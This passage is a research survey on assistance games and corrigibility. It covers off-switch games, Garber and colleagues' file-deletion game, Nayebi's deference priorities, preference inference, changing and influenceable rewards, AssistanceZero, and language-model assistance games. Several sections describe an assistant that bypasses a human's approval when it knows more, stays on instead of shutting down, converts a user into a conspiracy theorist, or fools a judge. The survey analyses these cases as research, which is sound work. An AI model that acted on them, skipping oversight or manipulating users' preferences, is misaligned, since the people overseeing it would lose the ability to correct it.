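Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the game, which was to spare designers from writing down the right reward function. Once people's signals can mislead, designers need the right prior, which is presumably just as hard to write. Russell answered a similar complaint by saying that writing a method for finding square roots is much easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably far simpler than the values themselves, but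 he doesn't think anyone has such a rule.

Neth also questions two premises about how the assistant reasons. The first is that it maximises expected utility. An assistant that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because it might be misleading. The second is that the assistant is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, but doing so is computationally intractable in general. Even if such failures are rare, Neth argues, a single one could be irreversible.

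### When the human can't see what the assistant sees

Even when there are no bugs and the human is rational, the assistant may have good reason to bypass her if it knows something she doesn't. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, show this with a game about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

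| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code it is asking about. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code would lose her 1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would gain her 2 on average. This arrangement is worth 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because she then knows that any code it asks about is modern. That is worth 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

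The best remedy is for the assistant to tell the human everything it has seen. Always waiting is then optimal again, and in this game it is worth 2. But giving her more information, short of everything the assistant has seen, can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the game, she at first sees only the first digit of her version number, and the assistant does best by always waiting. If she can see the whole number, it does best by running one kind of code without asking.

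According to the payoffs in the table, she is better off when the assistant bypasses her. Garber and colleagues still worry about the bypassing, because a payoff function may leave out part of what she wants.

Their game still has only one round, and asking questions has no downside. They cite an analysis by Freedman and Gleave, posted on a forum, of what can happen without these assumptions. When there are many rounds, a shutdown order in response to one proposal shows only that this proposal was bad, so the assistant may do better by staying on and proposing something else. Letting the human answer "not that, but stay on" easily fixes this problem. The burden of answering questions is harder to deal with. Hardly anyone wants a household robot that asks before picking up each mug, so a good assistant will skip questions when it is fairly sure of the answer. Whether that is safe depends,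 again, on whether its confidence is justified.

### Putting deference first

An assistant could also defer for reasons that have nothing to do with uncertainty about preferences. *The Veto Variable* mentions a proposal by Elliott Thornley for a machine that has no preference about how long it keeps running. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant five objectives, in order of priority:

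1. Wait for the human's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible side effects.
5. Do the task.

The assistant scores +1 on the first objective for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. The weights make this difference larger than any combined gain on truthfulness, side effects and the task, so the assistant waits however valuable the task looks. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits, whatever each side knows and however often the human makes mistakes. Always waiting would lower the value of the file game from 7/4 to 1 unless the assistant could also tell the human which code it had.

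An assistant that always waits for the human's decision doesn't guarantee a good outcome. To prove that people end up no worse off on average, Nayebi needs two more assumptions: being switched off must be harmless on average, and the human must shut the assistant down whenever her information suggests that carrying on would be worse. The second assumption relies entirely on her judgment, which is a problem if the human is a toddler in a self-driving car built this way.

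Over many rounds, the guarantee becomes an upper limit on the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The limit is proportional to the errors in the assistant's learned objectives and planning, but it also grows with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, this growth alone multiplies the errors by about 170 over 100 rounds and about 2.3 million over 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for a machine that runs for a long time, unless the errors are minute. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine, such as one that a hacker has altered, will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

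Under this design, the assistant mainly loses the freedom to act alone when it has good reason to. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to reduce performance a lot, and that the argument that they are needed still lacks important assumptions and evidence.

Carey's objection applies here too. Nayebi's theorem allows for small errors in the learned objectives, but a flipped sign on the first objective would reward the assistant for acting without permission. Still, programmers can far more easily check whether a machine waited for approval than whether it understands what people want.

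## Learning what a person wants: human models and trained assistants

Russell's third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about what people want. But behaviour depends on what a person wants and on how well she pursues it, and an observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose someone pays for a gym membership every month but never goes. She may want to exercise and keep putting it off, or she may like having the membership and not want to exercise. A helpful assistant would book her a class in the first case and leave her alone in the second, but it can't tell which case it faces from this behaviour alone.

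### Why behaviour isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching a person for longer doesn't settle what she wants. They describe her as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and blind spots. Even an observer who knows her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, still has to work out which R and p produced it, given only that p(R) = π. Every possible reward function fits, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it is given.

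The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and she always picks the worst action available.

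Each of these takes barely more code than the behaviour itself. A sensible account of her wants and biases probably takes more. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner in the sensible account gives another that fits just as well and is about as short. Simplicity therefore can't tell an assistant whether to help her or thwart her. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is very short.)

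Designers therefore have to supply assumptions about how behaviour relates to wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't establish them. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. In an assistance game, these assumptions form the human model.

The usual human model, the noisily rational one from the off-switch game, assumes that people rarely make serious mistakes. It misleads an assistant when someone keeps making the same mistake. If a woman who wants to exercise skips the gym for a year, the assistant would conclude that she dislikes exercise.

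When the model is right, though, mistakes are useful evidence. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If she is noisily rational to a known degree, and her estimates of her own enjoyment become accurate over time, the observer can learn how much she values each option, up to a constant, by counting her choices. If the observer assumes only that she eventually does about as well as if she had always chosen the best option, it can still learn which option is best. But once she has settled on thrillers, her choices give little evidence about the other genres, so no method is guaranteed to show how much worse they are. The assistant in the paperclip game went wrong because it lacked the same information.

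### Preferences that change

In the original game, θ never changes. An assistant built on that assumption has to treat a change of mind as new evidence about what the person wanted all along. It also cannot represent the possibility that it caused the change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change over time, partly in response to what the machine does. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is positive by the third round, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings will convert him. A system that goes by his original preferences won't, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned those preferences, it will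 keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

Using the original preferences doesn't reliably stop the system from changing people either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows his original preferences should encourage him. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original preferences count.

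They compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each:

| What the assistant maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Each moment's reward, as the person rates it at the time | It can gain by making her easier to please |
| The whole history, as she rates it at the end | It can ignore her earlier objections |
| The whole history, as she would have rated it at the start | It can lock in her early preferences |
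| Reward under the preferences she would have had without it | It can't help her improve on those preferences |
| Her ratings at the time, without altering how her preferences develop | There may be almost nothing it can do |
| Only the next moment's reward | It may choose clickbait, and it can't plan ahead |
| Reward under one chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| Only improvements that she would accept under all her possible preferences | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

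These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine already knows all of a person's possible preferences and how its actions would change them, so a better human model wouldn't solve the problem. Someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. The mathematics doesn't settle this, since the same numbers can also describe a story in which the influence seems welcome. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of legitimate influence.

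### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Earlier work had solved only small assistance games, usually with about ten goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A player copies a house from a blueprint, which serves as θ, and the assistant works on the same plot but can't see the blueprint. They share a score, which rises by a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly and falls by a point when either does so wrongly. The assistant can dig out the foundation once the player has marked its outline, but it needs to know much more about the house to add the final decorations.

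With a fixed model of the player, the game becomes a POMDP, which researchers often tackle with ordinary reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a popular algorithm called PPO, but it failed because the reward was too noisy. Much of the reward depended on the player, whom the assistant could influence only indirectly, and even a sensible guess about the next block could lose a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

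A heavily tuned version, which rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, still built just 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding it this way could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman level at chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. That kind of search needs to know what each move leads to and how much it is worth. In the building game, both depend on things the assistant can't see, so a neural network predicts them from the history of play. It has four outputs:

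- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the player might take next;
- the actions that look most promising for the assistant;
- an estimate of the points still to come.

The search uses these predictions to simulate what might happen next, averaging the reward over the possible houses. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to better predict the real houses, the player's moves, the search's choices and the points earned. The probabilities over houses approximate the assistant's belief. When the researchers removed the network's memory of earlier moves, the assistant stopped being useful.

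With the same simulated player that PPO had trained with, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158.

### Simulating the player

An assistant that works well with a simulated player may not work well with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight human models with recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. The table shows four of the models. The prediction error measures how badly a model predicted what people did next when building alone.

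| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal planner (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Near-optimal planner (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation of real players | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 25% | 95% |

The planners predicted people badly because they were far too efficient. The imitation model was best at predicting single actions, but its small errors seemed to add up, so it built too slowly. The combined model searches for good actions but favours those a person would likely take. It matched the actions and speed of real players fairly well, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant. Assistants trained with the near-optimal planners were the worst at helping the other simulated players.

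The experiment avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the researchers told people what to build and could therefore distinguish mistakes from preferences. Outside an experiment, nobody has a separate record of a person's goals against which to check their actions.

The simulated player needed 245 actions alone and 179 with the final assistant, which built about 26% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant to imitate a human expert helper, but it built about 3% of the house and saved the player about four actions.

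Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with three different helpers, in random order, after a practice round. They rated the helpers out of 5:

| Helper | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

Players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it put several blocks in the wrong place, a player could break one or two and it would remove the rest.

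This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for a task with a fixed, well-defined goal. It is weaker evidence that the approach beats reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots, because the imitation-trained assistant corresponds only to an earlier stage of that process. In full RLHF, people compare a model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues left this out because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater can't easily say whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. The experiments also didn't test whether the assistant would let a player switch it off.

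### How well an assistant can learn

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to learn to play well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026), which Russell co-authored, proves a guarantee for a simpler game. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both get a reward. Her preference can change between rounds. The benchmark is the average reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with all her preferences known in advance. The paper's algorithms run in a practical (polynomial) amount of time and guarantee the human and assistant an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark, minus a gap that shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

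The number comes from the difficulty of choosing what the assistant should offer. Suppose the human has k possible actions, which serve only as signals. The assistant's policy assigns a response to each signal, giving her a menu of k responses from which she picks whichever suits her. The best menu satisfies her as often as possible, but the number of menus grows exponentially with k, so checking them all would take too long.

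A quick alternative is to build the menu one response at a time, each time adding the one that satisfies her in the most new cases. The best menu has only k responses, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best menu's value, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method, but it also relies on each extra response adding less when the menu is already good.

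They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems thought to be intractable. This limit applies to the worst case, and particular games may be much easier.

The guarantee also depends on three assumptions that are hard to meet with real people:

- **The assistant sees the reward after every round.** In the original game it can't, because the reward could reveal θ. Here the reward doesn't reveal the next round's preference, but the assistant still needs a reliable score for every interaction.
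- **The human follows a prescribed learning rule.** She calculates a good plan for both players, follows her part of it, and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.
- **Her preferences don't react to what happens in the game.** They can change, but only in a sequence fixed before it starts.

Without the last assumption, the guarantee can fail. Suppose a game has ten possible preferences and nine signals, and the pair scores only when the assistant identifies the current preference. An adversary who can choose each preference after seeing how the pair has played can hold the pair to an average of 50%. The best fixed policies would have scored at least 90%, and the guarantee would have required about 57%. Bob's preferences react to what the system shows him, so the theorem doesn't cover him, even though real preferences aren't chosen by an adversary.

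The proof also allows slow learning. In the basic version, the bound on the average shortfall from the 63% target shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal a change of plan, halving it takes about four times as many.

### Assistance games for language models

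RLHF rewards a chatbot for responses that people rate highly, which can include wrong answers that look right. It also usually scores one response at a time, so it does little to encourage questions that would help only later in the conversation. In an assistance game, the reward depends on how well the whole conversation serves what the user actually wants.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to train a language model this way. Developers would collect a large set of task descriptions and have one language model play a user with one of these tasks. The assistant would talk to this simulated user without seeing the description. Another language model would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For coding, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the program must pass. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

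They haven't tested this proposal. It should reduce the benefit of fooling the user, but the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge. The simulated user would also have to behave like real users, and it was already difficult to model people stacking blocks.

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) write that assistance games "have not yet been applied to modern LLM agents". They think this is partly because the games assume a fixed goal from a known set. But someone might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and later rule out dairy. In their "open-universe" assistance game, θ is therefore a changing set of goals written in ordinary language.

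Their method, GOOD, prompts existing language models rather than training a new one. After each exchange, a model proposes possible sets of goals and drops unlikely ones. In one version, it then compares the sets in pairs and scores each set by how often it wins. The assistant acts on sets that score well and can ask about the others.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. In each domain, at least one version matched or beat assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it, but cost somewhat more to run. Most users were simulated and language models did the scoring, although human raters gave similar rankings in a small comparison.

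In a separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison found the correct answer every time it was among the candidates, while simpler prompting found it 56–63% of the time. When a model had to come up with the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. Ranking possible goals well doesn't help if the right one isn't on the list, which is also Yudkowsky's worry about an assistant whose prior leaves out the truth.

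In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much her actions can affect what happens next. This avoids having to guess her goal. Typing predictable code gives her little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that part and leave the decisions to her. To create training examples, they take a partly written program and find the longest continuation that a language model rates as predictable enough. The assistant learns to write that much and then stop.

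In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%). All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which can differ a lot from everyday code.

Ellis and colleagues class their method as a special case of an assistance game, with empowerment used in place of the user's unknown reward. The method still needs a human model to predict what the user would type. The designers fixed empowerment as the objective in advance, so it could conflict with what a particular user wants. For example, she might prefer that the assistant make the decisions and finish the program.
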